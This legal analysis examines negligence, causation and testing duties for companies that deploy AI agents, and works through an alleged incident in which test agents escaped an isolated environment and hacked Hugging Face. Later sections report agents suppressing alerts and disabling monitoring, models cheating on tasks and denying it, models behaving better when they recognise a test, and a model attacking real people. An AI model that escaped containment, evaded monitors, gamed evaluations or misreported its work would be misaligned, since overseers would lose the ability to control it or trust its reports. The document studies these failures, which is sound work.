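Under *Stewart v. Motts*, reasonable care requires more precautions as the danger grows. The High Court of Australia took that idea further in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Pty Ltd* (1994).

General Jones stored a large quantity of vegetables in a building owned by the port authority. During building work, cartons of expanded polystyrene were stacked under the roof, near where a contractor was going to weld, and the authority knew about the cartons and the welding. The polystyrene contained chemicals that made it hard to ignite, but sustained heat turned it into burning liquid. Sparks or molten metal fell on the cartons, and the building burned down with the vegetables inside.

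The judges held the authority liable by five votes to two, although the contractor's employees had done the careless welding. The majority also abolished a separate rule, still part of English law, that imposed strict liability for dangerous things that escape from land. They reasoned that negligence now covered the same cases. The standard was still reasonable care, but if the danger is great enough, reasonable care may require diligence "so stringent as to amount practically to a guarantee of safety".

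*Strict Liability Restricted* (1994), a commentary on the case, objects that requiring a practical guarantee of safety is strict liability "in the guise of negligence". This is a fair criticism of the extreme case, because if no realistic amount of care would have satisfied the judges, there was little point in asking how careful the defendant had been.

Most agents are far from the extreme. An agent that only drafts emails for a person to send needs fairly ordinary care, even if it runs on the most capable model available. An agent that can delete a hospital's drug records is closer to the polystyrene example. Capability matters mainly when combined with access, because a stronger agent can do more with the same credentials and companies tend to give it more of them.

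### A better agent with more work

The hosting company's figures show how a more reliable agent can require more precautions. At 500 tasks a year, the old agent's expected loss was too small to justify the $40,000 review system. The company now replaces it with a better agent that errs half as often, once in 200,000 tasks. The new agent is so useful that the company gives it 8,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is now

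8,000 × 1/200,000 × $5,000,000 = $200,000 a year.

The review system still removes 90% of the risk, so it would prevent $180,000 in expected losses and costs $40,000. Under the Hand formula, the company is now careless if it doesn't use the system.

| | Tasks a year | Expected loss | Saved by the review system | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 500 | $25,000 | $22,500 | No |
| New agent, same work | 500 | $12,500 | $11,250 | No |
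| New agent, more work | 8,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | Yes |

The middle row supports the objection to the capability argument that a better system makes fewer errors and so should need less supervision. The objection is right if the amount of work stays the same. The review system then pays for itself only at 1,778 tasks a year, up from 889. In this example the extra risk comes entirely from the extra work, so the capability argument depends on companies giving better agents more to do.

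The result also assumes that the review system costs the same however much work the agent does. That is plausible for software that holds every deletion for a week. But if the $40,000 paid for people to review 500 tasks, reviewing 8,000 tasks at the same $80 each would cost $640,000, and the company could reasonably refuse to pay it. Growing use of agents therefore strengthens the case for automatic safeguards much more than the case for human review of every task.

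A company can be careless even if its agent is safer than the engineers it replaced, because the formula applies to each precaution separately. Suppose engineers used to do those 8,000 tasks by hand and made a destructive error once in 40,000 tasks, for an expected loss of $1 million a year. Switching to the agent saves $800,000 a year, so a company might be careless *not* to switch, and it seems odd to blame it for an accident with the safer option. But adding the review system would save another $180,000, so a reasonable company would do both.

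It is less certain whether the law would require the switch. *From Optional to Obligatory*, an article MacKenzie cites, denies that AI's statistical superiority dictates what tort law requires. In *Roe*, Somervell said that it would be wrong to infer negligence merely because some hospitals that stored ampoules in disinfectant already used a strong dye. Dr Graham had adopted the phenol as a safer method, and Denning observed that in escaping a known danger, he "unfortunately ran into another". Switching to an agent with a lower error rate can also bring new dangers. An engineer who misreads a name deletes one database, whereas an agent with the same misunderstanding might delete fifty before anyone notices. A company that relies on a lower error rate should know what kinds of errors remain.

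### Unpredictable behaviour and vague warnings

Greater capability could also make surprise a *better* excuse. An engineer can list most of the ways a simple script might fail, but nobody can do that for an agent that invents its own methods.

How much surprise excuses a company depends on which precaution it left out. Some precautions, such as an instruction not to stop backup jobs, work only if somebody predicts how the agent will cause harm. A company that failed to think of one such instruction among thousands has a reasonable excuse. It has no such excuse for leaving out an easy precaution that works whatever the agent tries, such as removing delete rights the agent does not need. The excuse is stronger when the agent needs the dangerous access to do its job.

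Warnings can also be too vague to act on. The 1951 textbook named a practice that anaesthetists should never follow. An engineer can learn almost nothing about what to change from "Agents may behave unexpectedly", and if that were all anyone had published, the second step of the capability argument would fail. Reports of particular incidents are more useful, because an engineer who reads that a coding agent deleted a live database despite safeguards knows which access right to check first.

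It is less clear how hard a company must look for such reports. American publications had mentioned colouring the disinfectant before the accident in *Roe*, and the judges did not blame Dr Graham for missing them. A company that sells database maintenance would probably have to follow its field more closely than a hospital anaesthetist did in 1947, if only because searching is much easier now. Blycha and colleagues would attribute a good deal of knowledge to managers. They believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, and argue that directors ought to know this about their own companies.

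### Judging after the accident

Jurors are supposed to judge the risk as it looked beforehand, but by the time of the trial they know what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgments, using a story based on the *Kinsman Transit* flood. They played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In the story, a city had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when debris might collect under it and dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

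One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. Two other groups heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The trial groups had to hold the city liable if the chance of a flood, judged on what the city knew at the time, had been above 10%. In one of these groups, the judge also warned participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently.

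In the planning group, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57% of the trial groups (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. The warning made almost no difference, since 56% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not. The participants were students who decided alone rather than deliberating as a jury. Nobody told the trial groups that the bakery had the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap.

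Hindsight bias is especially dangerous for the hosting company because the probabilities are so small. By the company's figures, the review system is worth buying once the yearly chance of a destructive error passes about 0.9%. With the old agent, the chance was 0.5%, so the company was right not to buy the review system. But jurors who know that the shop lost its database would fault that decision if they overestimated the chance by a factor of two. With the new agent and 8,000 tasks, the chance is 4%, so the company should lose even if the jurors have no hindsight bias.

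Hindsight can also bias professional judges. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal negligence case to 84 German judges, some of whom learned the outcome. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that those who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Knowing the outcome did not significantly change how foreseeable they thought harm *in general* had been. This last result offers at most weak support for the capability argument, which requires only general foresight, because the researchers suspected that the two groups had understood the general question differently.

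An accident can also be legitimate evidence of a bad decision, as *Hindsight Evidence* argues. If the old agent had destroyed a database in its first month, after about 42 tasks, the estimate of one error in 100,000 would look very doubtful. Jurors could reasonably conclude that the estimate was wrong, but they would still have to decide whether the company was careless to believe it. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes a separate bias that makes that decision harder, the tendency to assume that anyone who causes an accident has been careless.

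Kamin and Rachlinski suggest verdict forms that make jurors write down other ways events could have gone, because the studies that reduced hindsight bias had people state reasons rather than just imagine alternatives. The company can help its case by recording its estimate of the risk, and the reasons for it, before anything goes wrong. Jurors could then start from a figure set before the accident, although a careless estimate would help the customer instead.

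## Can a company answer that the system acted on its own?

A company that cannot argue that the harm was unforeseeable may still argue that the AI system, not the company, caused it. In one form of this defence, the company argues that the system is a separate actor, responsible for its own conduct. In the other, the company admits that it put the system to work but argues that the system's choice broke the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the harm. Both forms rely on the fact that usually nobody at the company chose the harmful act, just as nobody at the hosting company decided to delete the shop's database.

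### The system as a separate actor

Air Canada made the best-known attempt at the first form in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website while looking for flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, even if they had already flown. The airline's real policy, on a page the answer linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew at the normal price and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

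Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The tribunal said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

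Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which the claimant reasonably relied, so the tribunal still had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It found that the airline had not. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot and argued mainly that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

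The decision binds no other court. It also concerned a false statement to a customer, one of the few settings in which negligence law readily compensates purely financial loss, and an agent that deletes a database makes no such statement. But the refusal to treat software as a separate person from the company using it extends easily to the hosting company's agent, because that agent, like the chatbot, is not a legal person.

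The company could best argue that the system is like an independent contractor, since a business is often not liable for a contractor's carelessness. But a victim can sue a contractor, who can also carry insurance. If courts treated an AI agent as a contractor, the victim would have nobody to sue. Even hiring a real contractor does not always protect a business. In *Burnie*, the port authority had to pay for a fire that the welders had started.

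### The system's choice as a break in the chain

American lawyers call an event that breaks the chain of causation a *superseding cause*, and English lawyers call it a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act). For example, a driver who carelessly breaks a pedestrian's leg is normally not liable for further injuries if a stranger attacks the pedestrian in hospital.

The argument fails when the intervening act is what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), three officers had taken a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers allegedly went to bed and left them unwatched, and some of the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. Before any trial of the facts, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for what the boys had chosen to do. Lord Reid reasoned that a human act does not break the chain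 of causation if it was "very likely to happen" as a result of the defendant's carelessness.

The boys' independence did not help the Home Office, because its officers were responsible for supervising them. An agent's independence seems no better a defense for the company that deploys it. The hosting company limits and supervises its agent largely because the agent might choose the wrong thing to delete.

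A company could instead compare the agent's act to an extraordinary natural event, such as an unprecedented flood, which can also break the chain of causation. The dispute would then be about how extraordinary, and so how unforeseeable, the act was. The Post Office lost that dispute in *Hughes* even though its lamp had behaved unpredictably.

A deployer can still win on scope of liability, as the hosting company might if its agent had delete rights but only slowed the shop's site. But the company would have the same defence if a simple script had slowed the site, so the agent's autonomy doesn't strengthen that defence.

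### What California's statute bars and what it leaves

California has put part of this reasoning into a statute, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section covers a wide range of defendants. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system, with varying levels of autonomy, that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that affect physical or virtual environments. The section would cover the hosting company, the developer of its model and any firm that adapted the model in between. On its face, it would also cover a private person who lets an assistant agent book flights.

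None of them becomes liable just because the section applies. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the section expressly preserves any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It also preserves evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which matters when a court divides responsibility by percentage. For the hosting company, the section would probably work like this:

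| The company's answer to the shop | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the database, so the company did not cause the loss | Barred |
| No reasonable company would have foreseen a deletion of this kind | Allowed |
| A failing disk would have destroyed the same data that night anyway | Allowed |
| The developer knew of the flaw and concealed it | Allowed |
| The agent's choice was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation | Unclear |

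The last answer is awkward because it combines an argument the section forbids, that the AI caused the harm autonomously, with one it permits, that the harm was unforeseeable. A sensible reading would let the company show that nobody would have expected such an act, but would not excuse the company merely because the AI acted autonomously. Courts have had less than a year to work this out.

The reference to other persons matters when someone tampers with an agent. If a stranger hid instructions in a file, and the hosting company's agent read the file and deleted the database, the company could argue that the stranger shares the blame, but not that the agent does. The shop could then make the ordinary argument about care that the company should have expected such tampering.

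On this reading, the section changes the result in few cases, since the autonomy defence was already weak. It mainly prevents defendants from spending a trial on whether the machine was to blame, so the parties have to argue about what the company should have foreseen and what precautions it took. Evidence of the agent's autonomy is still relevant to both issues. The company can use it to argue that this deletion was hard to predict, and the shop can use it to argue that the company should have limited the agent more tightly.

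### The attack on Hugging Face

Two lawsuits over an incident in July 2026 may test these rules. Agents that OpenAI was running in internal tests attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models it was using, so it was both developer and deployer.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, and the other was a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, in order to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into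 its servers to get them.

The State alleges in its complaint that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

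Much of the legal argument depends on what OpenAI knew before the attack. In the technical report that OpenAI released in August, it gave this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| May 26 | By this date, agents in the research environment have reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team observes disallowed internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cyber test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
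| July 5 | A second alert. Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut the service down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cyber tests after making fixes. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI. |
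| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident and stops the tests. |

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. It brings the claim through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over a business's unlawful practices if they have themselves been injured.

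LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from answering that the agents did the hacking. In its complaint, it argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST is asking only for a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to access computer systems without authorisation, directly or through agents. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

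Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. OpenAI maintains that the models' actions were unintended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control. An internal team's observations in May and the alerts of June 27 and July 5 give that allegation some support. But a company could know that its agents had misbehaved inside its own network without knowing that they were breaking into someone else's.

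According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's complaint also cites an independent report by METR, a research nonprofit, in which some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, and LASST might want them to do the same with an agent. *Moffatt* would not help it much, because that decision treated the chatbot as part of a website, and a website has no knowledge to attribute. A negligence claim would avoid this difficulty, because the plaintiff would only have to show what OpenAI should have known.

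LASST may also have trouble showing that it was injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, but OpenAI could answer that explaining such incidents is LASST's ordinary work. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which is a problem because the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, not LASST's.

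Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, but it is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that the nonprofit went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action, for what he called structural reasons. If Hugging Face did sue in negligence, it could explain much more simply who was harmed, though it might have to show that its loss was more than financial.

### The State's suit

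California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit in the same court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The State alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

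The State makes two claims. One, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The other is for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. The State wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, and any profits OpenAI made from the violations.

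Neither suit is a negligence claim, so a judgment in either would not directly set the standard of care. But whether an interference counts as a public nuisance in California depends partly on whether it was unreasonable, and courts decide that by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. A judge would therefore have to consider much of the same evidence as a jury in a negligence case. The case would still be less useful for judging an ordinary deployer, which buys a finished model and has no reason to run it without its safeguards.

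No court appears to have ruled on the substance of either suit by early December 2026, and everything in the complaints remains an allegation. In OpenAI's short direct response to the State, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to the reports that OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. For fuller answers to many of the allegations, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the incident, which it wrote before either suit.

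### Knowledge of the models

The State alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves. It also alleges that OpenAI was "well aware" that the models behaved unpredictably and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete tasks. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

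In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, and attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test tasks were impossible, the models kept working at them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their goals.

The two sides describe the same event at different levels of detail. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would coordinate a raid on another company for the answers to a test. But the test environment was isolated to prevent this kind of harm, where a model with hacking skills gets out and attacks someone. OpenAI's report lists uncontrolled outbound network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address, so it is difficult to argue that the general danger was unforeseeable.

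Pusateri's point about other labs does not help OpenAI here, because if every major lab has identified the problem, a reasonable lab would have expected it. The point would be more useful as evidence that OpenAI's precautions were no worse than its competitors', if that was true.

How much the 80 incidents matter depends on when OpenAI learned of them. Any that it knew about before July are evidence of what it should have expected, but any that it discovered while reviewing old records in August are not. As in *Roe*, the court would need to judge OpenAI on what it knew, or should have known, when it ran the tests.

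### Containment

The State alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards in its experiments, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its security could not contain the models. LASST emphasises that OpenAI restarted the cyber tests two days after finding a serious compromise.

OpenAI answers that it could not measure a model's full abilities with the safeguards on. It had not given the agents direct internet access in this test, and the weakness that let them out in July was previously unknown. It says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Before restarting, it had also removed or blocked the routes it knew about.

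OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, but doing so made the isolation more important. It had removed one layer of protection from models it was asking to hack, and under *Stewart v. Motts* greater danger calls for greater precautions. OpenAI could compare itself to Dr Graham in *Roe*, who had guarded against the danger he knew about but could not see the crack that led to the harm. That comparison fits May much better than July, because by July OpenAI had evidence that agents had got out once and had taken over an internal service, so it had reason to plan for another unknown weakness.

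The Hand formula would compare the risk with the burden of a longer pause or much tighter network access. OpenAI imposed both after July 20, and acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". The burden was therefore mainly slower research, and it could be large for a company in OpenAI's position. California, like most states, restricts the use of later repairs to prove earlier fault, so the State could not simply point to those measures. It would need other evidence that they were reasonable in early July.

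### Monitoring

The State alleges that OpenAI assured the public it watched its experiments constantly, yet ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July, but it is more relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters because the State is seeking an injunction.

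According to OpenAI, the monitoring raised alerts and staff investigated them. But the on-call staff let the test continue in June, and in July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A court should take the point about hindsight seriously, but the observation in May, the alert in June and the compromise in July all came before the attack. Similarly, different members of the bus company's staff in *Hill* knew different parts of the danger. A company cannot easily escape blame by showing that its staff did not pass what they knew to the people in charge.

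OpenAI also says in its report that it believes the guardrails in its commercial products would have recognised the incident as unsafe, which may count against the company. A filter that blocks hacking would have spoiled the test, but a monitor that only alerts a person would not necessarily have done so. If OpenAI already had such a monitor and could have run it on the tests without affecting the results, the burden of that precaution would have been small.

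The two sides also appear to disagree about when OpenAI detected the problem. The State alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity internally. In the August report, OpenAI says its monitoring raised the alert on July 19, but it did not yet connect the alert with Hugging Face. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the attack.

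Both versions can be partly right. OpenAI's tools detected strange behaviour without outside help, but the company identified the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the incident and the two companies had compared evidence. The earlier date may not help OpenAI, because if it knew in June that its agents were out of control, it needs a good explanation for letting the tests continue. If it did not know, its monitoring was poor.

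## How can a company show that it understood the system?

Much of the argument about the attack on Hugging Face is about what OpenAI knew and when, because OpenAI built the models that carried it out. An ordinary deployer, by contrast, buys a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. After an accident, it may have to persuade a jury that it understood the model well enough to deploy it.

### What a deployer can know

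The hosting company can see the model's inputs and outputs, but it cannot examine the billions of numerical parameters in between and would learn little if it could. Rane writes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the only way to find out what a model has learned is to study its behaviour.

A company cannot rely on the model to explain its own behavior. Rane cites research in which language models gave plausible explanations that did not match what had produced their answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

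For a deployer, then, understanding the system has to mean something modest, namely knowing which failures others have documented, how the agent behaves on the company's own tasks, and how far to trust each kind of knowledge.

A deployer has an advantage in testing a system on its own tasks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, notes that the deployer may know the field of use better than the developer or even the user. The first practice it lists is to evaluate whether the agent suits the task. The hosting company knows that its engineers rename databases during moves and that some customers' sites go down for maintenance at night, which a developer would probably not think to test for.

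One of Rane's examples shows why the limits matter too. An image classifier learned to identify wolves very well, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs used to train it. It would have passed any test made up of similar photographs. Similarly, the hosting company's agent might have learned that a name ending in "old" marks an unwanted copy, and it would then pass every test in which that is true.

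### The records

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system card, with notes on what the company changed after reading it | The company knew about the published failures and responded | Failures that the developer missed or withheld |
| Tests on realistic tasks | Roughly how often the agent fails at work like the company's own | Rare failures, and situations nobody thought to include |
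| A risk assessment dated before launch | What the company expected to go wrong, and why it thought its precautions were enough | Whether its estimates were any good |
| Retests after each model update | The earlier results still apply | Changes that the company did not notice |

The company's notes matter more than the system card itself. If nothing shows that anyone acted on the card, it mainly proves that the company had been warned, which helps the customer's case. Suppose the card reports that the model sometimes stops other programs to get past an obstacle. A note from the month before launch, recording that an engineer removed the agent's permission to stop backup jobs, is good evidence that someone read and understood the card.

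A company can read a developer's reports carefully and still not learn about problems the developer missed. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

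Developers also withhold information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help its competitors. The study did not cover how agents treat databases, but a developer could have the same reason for withholding details of how its agents fail. A deployer would then have a fair excuse for not knowing about those failures, but it has no such excuse for a flaw described in the system card.

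Retesting is the easiest of the four to neglect, because the model can change without the company doing anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study of how consistently models answer simple questions, left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was redirecting requests to a newer model. A company whose agent relied on the old model could have ended up running an untested one without changing any code.

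### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agent destroys a live database on a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent test tasks without destroying one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is a *95% upper bound* on the failure rate.

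| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Destroyed databases this allows in 8,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.4 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.04 |

The figure of 24 destroyed databases a year is an upper bound, not an estimate. An agent that has passed a thousand tests will probably destroy fewer, but the tests alone cannot rule out 24. Negligence law does not require 95% confidence, but even at 50% confidence the bound would be five or six destroyed databases a year.

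The hosting company put its new agent's rate of destructive errors at one in 200,000 tasks. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 600,000 tests without a destructive error, equivalent to 75 years of work at 8,000 tasks a year. Even at that error rate, the $40,000 review system was well worth buying. To justify going without it, the company would have to show an error rate below 1 in 900,000, which would take about 2.7 million such tests. If each test cost more than a cent and a half, the testing would cost more than running the review system for a year.

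No court could reasonably expect a database host to run 2.7 million tests. But a company that has run a thousand should not present those tests as proof that a rare disaster will not happen.

Small test suites are good at finding common failures. If an agent fails once in a hundred tasks, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. A company that skipped these tests and then lost a customer's data to such a common failure would have little defense. If a test fails and the company changes the agent, it has to restart the count, because the earlier successful runs came from a different system.

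### Why real tests prove less

The 3/n rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the checker catches only half of them, the bound doubles, so a thousand tests with no detected failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Failures can be hard to recognize. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes reviewing runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong, but the model had reported numbers that differed from the ones in its code.

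The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and Kelly and colleagues have the best evidence on whether they are. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, most of them easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put every question to 18 models six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries in a family, four at each question. The middle column below shows the whole-family rate that the single-try rate would imply if errors were independent.

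| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries, if errors fell at random | Right on all 16 tries, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

Two models differ in accuracy by less than 7 points on a single try but by more than 29 points when they have to be right every time. Single-try accuracy is the usual headline figure, but it is a poor guide for a company that plans to run an agent 8,000 times a year.

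The measured figures are much better than the middle column because the errors cluster on particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11. Such clustering can reduce the number of independent trials in a company's tests. If the hosting company runs 100 different tasks ten times each, and the result depends entirely on the task, its thousand trials count as only 100 independent ones, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.3%.

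A shortfall usually includes both consistent and occasional errors. About half of the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues found came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. A company can find the occasional errors by repeating a test, but it needs a new variant of the test to find the consistent ones.

Kelly and colleagues' percentages do not carry over to a database agent. They chose questions that some model had gotten wrong, they gave the models no tools, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. People working without aids also got about 9% of a sample of the questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues cite other research in which the consistency of agents improved more slowly than their accuracy, so the general pattern probably holds for agents too. Low reasoning effort also reduced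 GPT-6.2 Astra's score for being right every time, from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that lowers reasoning effort to save money has changed its system and should test it again.

A third assumption is that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Tests run only in office hours would have missed the ten minutes each night when the shop's site was down. Replaying a random sample of past jobs at the times of day they originally ran would have been more likely to include that period.

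The last assumption is that the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

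peralice found a change that would flatter the agent. Adding one line to a test, stating that it measured agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The problem is not confined to American models, since Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching their US counterparts.

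Since the error can run in either direction, a company cannot correct for it by adding a margin. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, whether or not the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. The paper examines a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A company that ignored such a result would have trouble explaining why to a jury.

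### A conclusion that outsiders accepted on evidence they did not

Even a developer with full access to its own models can struggle to prove that it understands them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (unintended behaviour). Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

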